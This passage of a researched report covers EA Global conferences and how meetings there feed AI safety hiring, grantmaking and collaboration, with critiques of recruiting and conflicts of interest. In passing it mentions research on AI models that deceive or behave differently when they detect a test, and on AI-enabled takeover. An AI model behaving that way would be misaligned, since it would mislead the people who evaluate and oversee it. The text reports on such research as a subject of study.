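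These meetings are more delicate when one person can influence whether the other gets a job or funding. One young woman reported several ambiguous job or collaboration offers from people who were also asking her out. The code of conduct bans using the app or scheduled meetings for romantic purposes, but an ambiguous offer is hard to report, and someone who needs a job may not feel free to object. Attendees can take such problems to CEA's community contact people at the event.

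*Power dynamics between people in EA*, by a community liaison at CEA, says organisations should have policies for clear differences in power, such as between a grantmaker and a grantee. Formal rules would be too heavy-handed for the many smaller differences, so the more powerful person has to take care. Most one-to-ones between a student and a well-known researcher involve one of these smaller differences. The researcher may have no money to give, but a grantmaker may later ask what they thought of the student. *COI policies for grantmakers* therefore suggests that conflict-of-interest rules could be useful for people who regularly give opinions on applicants, as well as for full-time, part-time and volunteer grantmakers.

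In January 2026 CEA added three rules to the code of conduct, which bar attendees from recording others without permission, promoting their own services excessively or misrepresenting their credentials (Darnell and Harling, 2026, *Minor updates to the EA Global Code of Conduct*). CEA added the recording rule partly because it expects AI recording devices to become more common. People who break the code may get a warning, lose their place without a refund or be refused entry to future events.

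### Events timed beside EA Global

Many attendees travel a long way, so other organisers schedule events for the days before or after a conference. CEA also did this in 2023, when it planned the Summit on Existential Security for the week after the Bay Area conference. According to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, the summit was for professionals working to reduce existential risks and would have about 160 guests, a tenth as many as an EA Global. They would all stay at the venue and spend much of their time in group sessions on important questions that no single research group covered.

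The Summit did not take applications. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and CEA asked about 25 people to recommend others who were less well known. People with fewer connections had often gained the most from similar events. Senior people at the Summit do not have to sort through meeting requests as they do at EA Global, because the event excludes nearly everyone who would send them.

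CEA held another Summit in 2026 and surveyed the guests that February. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published put the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 at a median of 25%. Their median estimate for when there would be an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. Forty-three of them wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Guests who wrote memos broadly agreed that AI safety lacked talent more than money.

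One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, and thought those views covered perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic also objected that the organisers had put memos about AI-enabled takeovers on the reading list, then polled the guests and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards certain views, as one would expect at an event on existential risk, but said that guests' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent and that many guests had probably answered the survey before reading any. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the reading list, but the results still describe only people CEA chose to invite. Another commenter named five other schools of thought on these risks, and a guest said that about half of them were decently represented.

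The AI for Animals conference of March 2025 was more open. Li and the other organisers deliberately held it a week after EA Global and filled the days between with smaller events. They used EA Global's document templates, paid for Swapcard and gave discount codes to EA Global attendees. About 250 people came in person, and fees ranged from $75 to $800 according to need. The 85 people who answered the survey, mostly in-person attendees, reported an average of seven new connections, three of which they thought might help their work. Both averages are about a quarter lower than at EA Global's 2024 catastrophic-risk conference. The organisers also put up about 50 people in shared houses, and at least one promising project on invertebrate welfare grew out of conversations there.

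### AI safety conferences outside EA

AI safety researchers can now also meet at events that are not EA-branded. FAR.AI, a research organisation, held a workshop in London on 2 and 3 March 2026 for more than 200 researchers, officials and people from industry. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists 34 talks, 19 of them lightning talks, on subjects such as detecting deception in AI models and enforcing the European Union's AI Act. The speakers came from Google DeepMind, universities, the British government's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. People who want to attend submit an expression of interest. FAR.AI scheduled the next workshop for July 2026 in Seoul, alongside ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

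The Curve, held at a cluster of converted houses in Berkeley, brings together people who disagree about AI. Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve* describes about 350 lab leaders, scientists, safety activists, lobbyists, political advisers and journalists. Many sessions took place in rooms the size of a living room. A safety researcher debated a journalist who doubted that intelligence alone would let an AI take over the world. The most crowded session was an interview with Joe Allen, a largely anti-AI figure aligned with Steve Bannon.

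| Event | Size | Who attends | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global London 2025 | 1,596 | applicants who meet CEA's bar | one-to-ones |
| Summit on Existential Security 2023 | about 160 planned | invited professionals | group sessions |
| AI for Animals, March 2025 | 250 in person, nearly 550 in all | people who register, and invited guests | talks, participant-led sessions and one-to-ones |
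| London Alignment Workshop 2026 | more than 200 | researchers, officials and industry staff | talks |
| The Curve | about 350 | AI insiders, critics, politicians and journalists | small discussions and debates |

These events have probably taken over part of what EA Global does for established AI safety people. A researcher with new results will find more specialists at a FAR.AI workshop, and someone who wants to argue with a sceptic or a member of Congress will do better at The Curve. Attendees at either event need no interest in malaria or farm animals. EA Global still grew in 2025, so any loss of specialists is not visible in its total attendance. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people attend both kinds of event.

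Beginners are much less able to use the new events as a substitute. A workshop of 200 people has little room for those still deciding whether to enter the field, although early-career researchers with results can get in. A speaker from MATS, a research training programme, gave one of the London lightning talks. Nanda spoke at the same workshop, and the previous June he had explained to strangers how to request a half-hour meeting with him at EA Global.

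## How meetings lead to AI safety jobs, grants and projects

A half-hour meeting at EA Global can persuade someone to apply for a job or grant, or give an employer or funder a reason to take their application seriously, but it doesn't usually decide whether they get it. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a third of people working on global catastrophic risks told Coefficient Giving that EA Global and EAGx had significantly helped them work out what to do with their careers.

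### Charity Entrepreneurship's recruiting

Charity Entrepreneurship, now also called Ambitious Impact, is one of the best-documented recruiters at these conferences, though it doesn't work on AI. It trains people to found charities and gives them money to start. In CEA's *Getting organizational value from EA conferences*, it reports that of 720 applicants in one round of its training programme, 325 (45%) had been to an EA Global or EAGx where it was present, and 169 (23%) had come to its workshops or office hours or talked to its staff one-to-one at those events. Founders who had been through the programme named the conferences among their top reasons for applying, along with friends, internships and the movement in general.

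The 45% probably overstates the effect of the conferences. People who want to found an effective charity are likely to go to EA events anyway, and many may have heard of the programme elsewhere. The 169 are better evidence, although some would have applied without talking to anyone, and the account doesn't compare their success with that of other applicants. Charity Entrepreneurship also believes that years of talks, workshops and career fairs helped make founding a charity a recognised career in EA. This is relevant to AI safety organisations whose jobs few people have heard of.

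CEA wanted other organisations to copy this approach at the 2023 conferences. It advised them to start with a specific goal and the list of attendees. For example, someone who wants a co-author for a paper on factory farming and pandemics could read every profile that mentions both animal welfare and biosecurity. They might find 30 such profiles and request meetings with the ten people who look suitable.

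An organisation that hopes to hire an operations associate at the conference should start about four weeks ahead. That allows a week to write the advertisement, two weeks to find candidates and arrange enough staff to meet them, and a spare week for problems. A talk, workshop or stall can attract people the search missed, but CEA asked for proposals at least six weeks in advance. After the conference, the organisation should check whether it met its goal and change its approach for the next one.

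### AI safety employers at the conferences

MATS, the research training programme, advertised two jobs before EA Global San Francisco in February 2026. It said that more than a dozen of its employees would be there and invited anyone interested to talk to them. One hire would build databases and other internal systems. The other would run admissions at least three times a year, each time for more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors, and would ask mentors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere what skills they needed. A candidate for the second job could ask the staff in San Francisco about details that don't belong in a job advertisement, such as how they tell good applicants from bad ones or which mentors are hard to please. MATS didn't say whether these conversations would affect its hiring decisions.

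Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco that month, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer doesn't name the conference, but *Upcoming conferences* listed EA Global for 13–15 February. Some registrants may not have attended, and the article doesn't mention any hires.

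Recruiting can also take years. Angelina Li volunteered at the Boston conference in 2017, and Amy Labenz noted her name because she had done well. Five years later, Labenz asked whether she would consider joining the events team, Li says in CEA's anniversary recollections (2025). Labenz also met Eli Nathan, who later ran EA Global, when he volunteered in 2018. Labenz could see how both volunteers worked under pressure, which gave her much better evidence than a one-to-one would have.

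SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, wants all its staff to keep this kind of record. *Building a high talent density organization*, a post by one of its staff, argues that the best candidates for a role often never see or answer the advertisement. It therefore recommends that employees tell colleagues about anyone impressive they meet, and that SaferAI keep the names even if it has no suitable vacancy. The post also recommends asking well-connected people for names on a call or over coffee, because few people stop to think of any when asked by email. Asking which of the researchers they have worked with is best at finding the important questions gets better answers than asking "Who is the best risk modelling researcher you know?", because it is more specific.

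The advice suggests why employers find conferences useful, though it isn't about them. In one weekend, an employer can ask a dozen well-connected people to suggest candidates and meet some of those candidates. According to the post, a strong candidate may need three or four conversations before entering a formal hiring process. A one-to-one at EA Global can be the first of these conversations.

Other organisations have also found that personal contact helps with hiring. When the Effective Altruism Foundation hired an operations analyst and a research analyst some years ago, it found promising candidates mainly through its own networks and the EA community. It believed that encouraging particular people to apply was crucial to the result.

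### Where the formal hiring round takes over

Personal contacts matter most when an organisation doesn't advertise the job. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), Evan Vandermeer of Open Philanthropy told a vet who wanted to work on animal welfare that many organisations run closed rounds, in which they invite only people they already know of. Vandermeer suggested volunteering, going to EA Globals and sending thoughtful applications, since an employer may remember even an unsuccessful applicant.

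However, Calum Richards, a recruiter at GiveWell, said in the same discussion that GiveWell fills a substantial majority of its roles through applications. It has made a few opportunistic hires, but none recently. Even so, GiveWell typically doesn't advertise a role that it has a good chance of filling through a closed round.

Once someone enters an open hiring round, a good impression at a conference may help much less. Mieux Donner's *From job posting to hire* is an unusually detailed account of such a round. Mieux Donner raises money in France for effective charities and doesn't work on AI. But it adapted its 2026 process largely from Charity Entrepreneurship's, and its thinking about open and closed rounds came mainly from a session on hiring at EA Global London that year.

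| Stage | Candidates | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Written application | 424 | 189 |
| Practical exercises and tests | 163 | 27 |
| Working session with staff | 27 | 9 |
| Final interview | 9 | 4 |

Mieux Donner hired three of the final four. The practical tasks eliminated most of the remaining candidates, and performance on them was almost uncorrelated with scores on the written application. Two of the four finalists came from a French job board that supplied only 60 applicants. The other two were among 237 applicants from outreach, referrals or a source that Mieux Donner couldn't identify. Four finalists are too few to rank the channels, but a public advertisement in the right place evidently found people as good as those the organisation approached.

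Knowing a candidate still made a difference in borderline cases. Mieux Donner advanced one candidate who scored 0.1 points below the threshold for a stage, because the person had volunteered for the organisation and staff already knew their strengths. It made exceptions for two others because of the quality of their work. An employer who remembers a good conversation from EA Global might do the same for a borderline applicant, though a half-hour conversation reveals much less than volunteering does.

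### From a conversation to a grant application

Grantmakers, like employers, worry about good people who never apply. evhub (2021) was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to protect humanity's long-term prospects. In *You can talk to EA Funds before applying*, evhub wrote that many people with ideas the manager would have liked to fund never applied, because they found the fund intimidating or didn't realise it might pay for their idea. evhub therefore invited private messages from anyone who had an idea but wasn't planning to apply.

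A one-to-one with a grantmaker can serve the same purpose. Suppose a software engineer wants six months' pay to study whether language models behave differently when they detect a test. The grantmaker can say whether the fund supports such work, ask what the project would produce, and point out that another group has already tried the first experiment. The engineer then revises the plan and applies in writing, and the fund decides. A guest manager at EA Funds writes in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* that the form is supposed to take less than two hours, and thinks applying is very often worthwhile. If so, the meeting may help most by getting the engineer to apply.

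*How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?* (OllieRodriguez, 2023) reports on a survey of about 500 people who had been to an EAGx or another event that CEA had funded. One respondent, who went to EAGxSingapore in 2022, said that without the conference they would never have received funding for independent research on AI alignment or had the courage to apply to MATS, which eventually accepted them.

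The survey went out three to eight months after the events, so the attendee was reporting what had already happened, not guessing on the last day that a new contact would be useful. The claim that they would "never" have got the money is less certain, because they might have heard of the funder some other way. The published answer omits the funder's name and who helped, so the decisive conversation could have been with a grantmaker or with another newcomer who had just applied. But the attendee's mention of courage fits the Long-Term Future Fund manager's explanation of why good ideas go unfunded.

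### When the adviser becomes the evaluator

Another survey respondent met someone who recommended applying for a planning grant and later evaluated that grant. The application succeeded, which let the respondent work full-time on their organisation. CEA removed its name from the answer, so it isn't clear whether the organisation worked on AI.

The evaluator had presumably heard the founder explain the idea and answer questions, which gave them an advantage over a stranger in judging it. But the evaluator had also suggested the application, and it is awkward to reject someone after encouraging them. People also tend to judge an idea more kindly once they have endorsed it. An equally good founder who couldn't afford to attend would not have had that conversation or encouragement.

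AI safety has so few grantmakers that it would be impractical to stop them from assessing anyone they had met. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety grew from $40 million in 2024 to an expected $130 million or more in 2025, according to *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau* (2025). The funder has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. In its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member estimates that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. People who give out this much money in a small field will know many of the applicants.

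The Coefficient Giving post also describes headhunting founders as part of a grantmaker's work. A grantmaker who does this chooses the person before assessing the project, so the combination of roles in the survey answer may be fairly common.

A workable rule would require evaluators to record how they know an applicant and whether they suggested the application. A colleague with no such history could then check the decision, and evaluators would withdraw if the applicant was a friend, housemate or partner. As the post on conflict-of-interest policies suggested, the rule should also cover part-time and volunteer grantmakers. Someone who meets one of these grantmakers at a conference may not know that the grantmaker could later assess their application. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* is by someone who made grants part-time, both as a guest manager at the Long-Term Future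 Fund and elsewhere.

### Donors who work at AI companies

Fundraisers gained a new reason to attend in 2026. Anthropic went public that November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities are preparing for large donations and that the company matches employees' gifts of stock. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees and expected medium-sized donors to matter a great deal. The Information's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare and Other Obscure Causes* describes philanthropies talking to possible donors at AI companies.

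Neither article mentions EA Global, and Shorb may have met these people anywhere. But so many Anthropic employees registered in February that the conference is an obvious place to look for them. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and EA Global returns to San Francisco that March. An AI safety organisation seeking their donations could reasonably plan its first conversations with them there.

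Such donations raise another conflict of interest, because some AI safety organisations evaluate the companies where the donors work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has noted that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major funders of non-profits that might externally review the company.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. This rule would allow a donation from an Anthropic engineer who met METR's staff at a conference but had no part in such decisions. But METR said it had generally been stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The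 Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policies on donations from these companies' employees.

METR's approach seems the safest for an organisation whose value depends on outsiders trusting its tests. But it rules out some of the people most likely to understand the work and want to fund it. A group that trains students has much less reason to refuse the same engineer's money, because it doesn't evaluate Anthropic's models.

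### Finding collaborators

Conferences also help people find collaborators. At the 2026 conference in London, MIT FutureTech made contacts who could supply the lab with data, funding or readers in government. They also included staff of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The lab published its account on 31 May, the last day of the conference, too early for any of the meetings to have led to a paper or a grant.

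In CEA's survey of EAGx and other events, one respondent said they had started a project with ten people they met, and the group was still meeting every week. Another had obtained a grant together with three new contacts. A third said that fellow AI safety researchers had helped them enter the field, explore research agendas and plan a trip to the United States, and that they were still in touch. Others had less to report, including one who had found people in other countries with similar projects, had some fruitful discussions with them, and said they might work together in future.

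Experienced people sometimes start these conversations. Frances Lorenz, now on CEA's events team, flew from Canada to EA Global London in 2021 while trying to build an AI safety community. She says in the recollections from CEA that Sawyer Bernath noticed this and contacted her to offer advice. Bernath then ran BERI, an organisation that supports research on existential risk. Robert Harling spent EA Global London in 2023 looking for collaborators and advisers for EA Cambridge, where he then worked, and talking to people he might hire.

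People can easily lose touch with new contacts after a conference. *Reflect & Connect*, a morning event in London after EA Global, gave attendees who work in AI safety time to decide what to do next. It filled up with 55 participants and opened a waiting list.

Papers don't normally record where their authors met, so it is hard to tell how much AI safety research began with meetings at these conferences. A conference may also bring together people who would soon have met anyway. Two researchers who study the same kind of model failure will probably read each other's papers, but someone in Singapore with no publications might wait much longer to find a collaborator.

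### What a job board could replace

Employers could publish some of the information that now circulates at conferences, and early news of openings would be the simplest to publish. GiveWell's Richards suggested, without much confidence, that people who approach a large organisation should talk to its research staff instead of its recruiters, because researchers may know of needs that haven't yet become vacancies. EA Global makes those researchers easy to reach, but an organisation that expects to hire in three months could say so on its website and let everyone prepare. This would be harder for a role that nobody has defined yet, and an employer that has chosen a closed hiring round doesn't want to announce the job.

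Employers can answer practical questions about a job without a conference. Mieux Donner published a long list of answers and held an online question session, which about 70 people attended live. After that, candidates had almost no questions left. Some still asked for a private call, but the organisation declined and offered to add its answers to the public list.

Much tacit knowledge depends on who is asking. A former civil servant may want to know whether a particular safety group would value 20 years in government, and an experienced colleague can answer after hearing what the work involved. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a 2026 online panel, describes the route into jobs such as programme manager and chief of staff as largely informal, relying mostly on referrals and familiarity with the field. The panel aimed to explain that route to outsiders over Zoom, so some of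 this knowledge can evidently be shared without a conference.

References are also hard to replace, partly because employers get so many applications. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which is based on interviews with job seekers and employers, describes an organisation that received 670 applications for one position. According to interviewees and an earlier article, employers spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each candidate. A 25-minute one-to-one therefore gives someone at least five times as much attention as a first reading of their CV. One recruiter in the interviews had also spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs, a problem that a meeting or a trusted colleague's recommendation would quickly expose.

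A good work test is better evidence of technical skill than a recommendation, and anyone can take one without travelling to a conference. It is weaker evidence of whether someone is reliable over months or pleasant to work with, so a former colleague's opinion helps there. Most conference contacts can't vouch for either quality, but they may know somebody who can.

Some employers also count attendance in a candidate's favour. Five of the people interviewed about hiring described questions about values that really measured familiarity with the community, such as which events or programmes a candidate had attended. Attendance is weak evidence of anyone's values, especially now that CEA accepts most applicants, and relying on it penalises people who couldn't travel or had never heard of the event. Employers could ask candidates directly what they care about, but that can go wrong too. After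 nearly a decade in EA, Richards once lost out on a job because the short answers on the form didn't show enough commitment to EA's ideas, and learned the reason only a year later.

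## The criticism that the conferences are a career funnel

Critics sometimes call EA Global a career funnel because it draws in many people and moves a few of them into particular jobs. Some dislike the emphasis on careers itself. Others object that AI safety has too few jobs, that the conferences help the companies building the most capable AI to recruit, or that employers hire too many people they already know.

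### A conference for candidates

*What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* describes the conferences as chances to make connections, exchange ideas and attend talks, which could apply to a gathering of friends as well as a job fair. According to Tristan Williams (2024), in *Thoughts on the Purpose of EAGs*, they serve at least four purposes (learning, professional contacts, friendship and impact on the world), and CEA hasn't made clear how these fit together. The purpose an organiser prioritises affects even small decisions, such as how to pair people at an AI safety meetup. An organiser who wants people to network will pair strangers, one who wants better research will pair people working on the same problem, and one who wants mentoring will pair people by years of experience.

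Williams thinks friendship deserves more weight. For people who live far from a large EA group, the conferences are among the few places where the movement feels like a community. Williams also cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that the 1960s counterculture had most of its influence later, once its members had risen in their careers. On Williams's reading, they kept their values because they had formed close friendships around them, and professional contacts alone would not have been enough. Williams acknowledges the objection that donors gave the money to help others, not to make attendees happier.

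CEA's count of connections doesn't separate friends from professional contacts. Williams takes "favour" in the survey to mean a personal favour and gives a low number, but someone who thinks of a job referral might give a much higher one. CEA's survey of about 500 people, most of whom had been to an EAGx, doesn't separate the two either. New connections were the most common source of value (44% mentioned them), ahead of new career options (38%) and learning about causes (30%). Attendees clearly care about careers, but some of those connections may be friends.

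At the 2022 San Francisco conference, one attendee asked 13 others for their criticisms of EA. One complained that there were too few deep conversations and that people kept repeating the same points about AI risk. Another, several years into a conventional career, couldn't see a way from there to more useful work. But nearly everyone was having a good time. The interviewer approached a person standing in a corner, hoping to find someone unhappy, but the corner was the meeting point for a one-to-one. Unhappy attendees are hard to find this way, and one interviewee said they went to the nap room when they felt low.

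CEA replies that EA Global is a professional event and that people with other needs can go elsewhere. In 2022 it pointed them to local groups, online events for donors, and EAGx conferences, which served about twice as many people as EA Global. *Upcoming conferences* listed four EAGx events, four EA Summits and an online conference between mid-October 2025 and the end of January 2026. Organisers also schedule some sessions that aren't about careers. EAGxBerkeley had an "Anything but EA" hour, with no talks or bookable one-to-ones, and a 2024 EA Global closed with two survivors of the bombing of Japan describing their experiences. Williams also wanted more meetups, but Ollie Base of CEA's events team warned that meetups vary more in quality than talks and that a bad one can be alienating.

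This reply justifies turning down someone who only wants to see friends, but it is a weaker answer to proposals that would take up little time. Williams once booked one-to-ones for the early evening in London and so missed the chance to keep talking to people over dinner. Leaving an hour or an evening unbooked would help with that and still leave most of the weekend for work. Williams argues that friendships made at a conference keep people in the movement for longer but offers no data, and it is unknown whether they do.

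### More candidates than jobs

The attendee who collected criticisms in San Francisco had first suspected that EA urges people to attempt ambitious and unusual things, and that a few succeed visibly while many leave conventional careers and fail unnoticed. They asked four attendees how much EA had improved their own lives. Three put the benefit at 2, 2 and 11 years of healthy life, and the fourth put it at two weeks. The interviewer considered the theory effectively refuted, at least for people at EA Global. But people who have failed unnoticed are unlikely to be at the conference, so the four answers are weak evidence about them.

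Recent hiring figures are more worrying. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single position, which suggests fierce competition, although most people apply for several jobs, so there aren't 670 candidates for each one. If each applicant had applied for 40 similar jobs, there would be about 17 candidates per job, and if each had applied for 100, about seven. The 40 and 100 are hypothetical, but even seven candidates per job would leave six out of seven people without a job in the field.

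Training programmes also seem to be growing faster than some of the organisations that might hire their graduates. MATS takes more than 100 fellows at a time. When FAR.AI advertised for its first in-house recruiter, it had more than 40 staff and wanted to roughly double within 12 to 18 months. A single MATS cohort would outnumber those planned new jobs by more than two to one, and some of the jobs are not technical. This comparison exaggerates the shortage, because universities, governments and AI companies also hire for safety work.

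Employers such as Coefficient Giving, which is short of grantmakers, nevertheless say they can't find the people they need. Both sides can be right, because many applicants are near the start of their careers, while employers are short of people who can run a research team or decide which projects to fund. Hiring an experienced manager may even create jobs for beginners, who need someone to supervise them. CEA's 2024 decision to ease admission for experienced professionals therefore addresses the shortage better than admitting more students would.

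A larger applicant pool helps employers, but the benefit of each additional applicant shrinks quickly. If applicants arrive in random order, the 101st has about a 1% chance of being the best so far, and the 670th has about a 0.15% chance. But someone who leaves a good job to retrain as an AI researcher gives up the same salary whether they compete against 100 people or 669. One of the San Francisco critics called this kind of switch very costly and unlikely to succeed.

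The problem extends beyond research. In April 2024, Eli Nathan, the former lead organiser of EA Global, published *Why you might be getting rejected from (junior) operations jobs*. Local groups now advise people not to rely on one route. In June 2026 a San Francisco group held office hours for people moving into AI safety, and Effective Altruism SF's *Welcome to July* passed on some of the advice, which was to keep two or three routes going at once, such as a side project, a particular programme or networking.

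EA Global can't be the source of most of this competition. If 30% of its 2025 attendees worked on AI, as in the Friday-evening poll, that would be about 880 people, many of whom already had jobs. EAGx events, university groups, online courses and news coverage also bring people into the field. A conference may keep some people from making a bad decision, since an employer can tell them in a 25-minute conversation that they would need two more years of experience. But someone who has spent a weekend among people who work in AI safety may overestimate their own chances. CEA could correct this by telling attendees how many people apply for typical jobs and how many succeed.

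### Staff for the companies building the most capable AI

AI companies can attend EA Global openly. Google DeepMind has had a stall there, and an employee who ran it at two successive conferences said that they promoted alignment jobs but also answered questions about the company's other work, including jobs making its models more capable. The employee was responding to a critic who had accused the conference's job fairs of recruiting for non-safety roles at OpenAI and DeepMind. Anthropic's recruiters have also registered for an EA conference. EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Global*, a catalogue of posts about the conferences, lists Elon Musk and Holden Karnofsky among past speakers. Musk later helped found OpenAI and then founded xAI, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

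CEA doesn't seem to have published a rule on which AI companies may recruit at its conferences or what jobs they may advertise. A rule that covered only stalls would do little to limit recruiting, because recruiters can register as ordinary attendees and book one-to-one meetings.

CEA has also had a formal tie to Anthropic through its chief executive, Zachary Robinson. In spring 2025 he sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. The trust is supposed to hold Anthropic to its public mission, so a trustee might well be one of the company's sterner critics. Still, anyone who wanted CEA to restrict Anthropic's recruiting would have had to persuade an organisation run by one of Anthropic's trustees.

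Attendees were arguing about such jobs before Anthropic became popular with them. At EAGxBerkeley in 2022, one attendee told three people in one day that their work seemed bad for the world. None of them disputed that AI might soon be lethal. One was a new graduate who had just taken a job on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, and was open to doing something else. Another ran a course that taught people interested in alignment to build neural networks. When the attendee asked whether most of the students would end up making AI more capable, this person said that so few people worked on safety that adding people to both safety and capabilities work would still improve the ratio.

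That is true, but it sets a very low bar. Suppose 10 people work on safety and 300 on capabilities. A course that produces one safety researcher and 29 capabilities researchers raises the ratio slightly, from 10:300 to 11:329. Any course improves the ratio if safety researchers make up a larger share of its graduates than of the field. But if safety researchers mainly need time, 29 extra people speeding up the technology could do far more harm than one extra safety researcher can offset.

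Some critics would go much further than closing a stall. Agrippa, in *Agrippa's Shortform*, favours shunning people who make AI more capable, as one might shun a nuclear arms lobbyist. A reader replied that for many people, capabilities work is the best preparation for a job in safety, and that splitting a career equally between the two is probably much better than never working on safety. This argument depends on people later moving to safety. Another critic looked at past attempts to place sympathetic people inside government agencies and concluded that most adopt the agency's values before they can change it. This critic expects that of ten safety researchers who join an AI company to influence it, at most one will succeed.

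In mid-2024 a forum writer asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI's vacancies from its job board, and also wanted the company excluded from the organisation fair at EA Global. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, but had apparently delivered nothing close to that and had disbanded the team. It had also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The head of the job board replied that listing a job didn't endorse the employer, and that the board now listed OpenAI jobs only in security and direct safety work. The head also argued that even a reckless company should have good security staff, because it would be worse if someone stole its models.

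Another reader thought a listing was a kind of endorsement regardless of the disclaimer, and doubted its value because anyone suited to a safety job at OpenAI would already have heard of the company. 80,000 Hours kept the listings but changed the note beside them to say "post" instead of "recommend" and to link to concerns about doing harm in such jobs. A stall at EA Global raises the same issue, though a visitor can ask the staff difficult questions.

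Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows how divided people in AI safety are about these companies. Carlsmith, who had spoken at the 2024 conference on catastrophic risks, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, responded with one word, "Sellout". *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an interview with her, begins with this episode. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, but admitted that the money might still distort his judgement. A reader asked why he was taking shares at all, when his work might one day lead him to conclude that the company should stop training or releasing a model.

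Anthropic's stock market flotation sharpened these complaints. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects that the flotation has made billionaires and multimillionaires of people who belong to the movement or are curious about it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that EA has grown too close to AI companies. Meanwhile David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused organisations linked to EA of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation, as eNCA reported. EA includes both people close to AI companies and people who want tougher regulation, and they can arrange to meet each other at EA Global.

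These companies would hire plenty of people without the conferences. Bloomberg Law's *Quants Earning Over $300,000 a Year Are Tempted by AI Startups* (2025) describes a party at a Manhattan rooftop bar where Anthropic staff urged about 150 financial researchers to apply for jobs. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, held a job fair at its 2026 conference and invited attendees to send their CVs beforehand. Closing EA Global to recruiters would barely slow the industry. It might affect safety teams more, because people who worry about catastrophic risks are easier to find at EA Global than at a party for hedge fund staff.

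Nobody knows how many attendees have joined AI companies because of the conferences, or what share of them work on safety. CEA could find out by asking attendees in its follow-up surveys which employer and team they joined. Restricting recruitment would worsen the shortage of jobs, since people who didn't go to Anthropic or Google DeepMind would compete for jobs at the non-profits.

### Hiring through acquaintances

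Effective Altruism SF tells people networking their way into AI safety to always ask for a "warm introduction" from somebody who knows both sides. This is good advice for a job seeker, but it also explains why critics worry about the field, since a person with no friends in AI safety has nobody to ask. EA Global can supply the first few contacts, but only to people who attend.

The critics fear that hiring through acquaintances also narrows what people in the field believe. One person interviewed in San Francisco in 2022 said that everyone in EA thought much the same, which made conversations boring. Another felt judged for still caring about climate change. The interviewer collected criticisms in person partly because people might not want to answer publicly for ones that were unpopular or mistaken. Someone who hopes for an introduction from a well-known researcher also has a reason not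 to point out that researcher's mistakes.

Attendees at the New York conference in October 2026 gave a different impression. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, told AFP that people in EA interpret its values differently and should embrace the differences. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, was put off when AI became a major cause in EA, but now thinks he was completely wrong. His change of mind could mean that the movement is open and persuades people with arguments, or that newcomers gradually adopt the majority view. The first explanation is at least as plausible as the second, because the case for AI safety was much easier to make in 2026 than ten years earlier.

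A related worry is that the movement recruits students before they have heard opposing views. This criticism fits the conferences poorly. CEA rejects a larger share of students than of other applicants, and according to a 2023 complaint on the EA Forum, EA Global London always falls during university exams, which an organisation intent on recruiting undergraduates would presumably avoid.

Employers have good reason to rely on recommendations from people they trust. FAR.AI, for example, tests advanced models for weaknesses and assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the European Union. Staff who do this may learn how to get dangerous information out of a model, and an employer can't easily tell from a CV whether they will keep it secret. A former colleague's word on this is fairly reliable in a small field, because anyone who recommends an unsuitable person will have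 to deal with the employer again.

Someone the candidate met at a conference can't offer that assurance, and an employer who relies on such contacts may miss people like the two Mieux Donner finalists who came from a public job board. An AI safety organisation could check this by recording where its applicants heard about a job and comparing their work test results. If applicants from public advertisements did as well as those who came through friends, it would have good reason to advertise more of its jobs.

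Attendees can also use their contacts to help people who have none. At one conference, a group of job seekers met early on, told each other what work they wanted, and spent the rest of the weekend watching for openings that would suit one another. Tristan Williams, who took part, recommends that both people in a one-to-one think about who else the other should meet. A newcomer who knew nobody could then get several introductions in a weekend. A 2023 proposal to let attendees apply to speak might similarly help unfamiliar ideas get heard.

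## Regional events: EAGx and EA Summits

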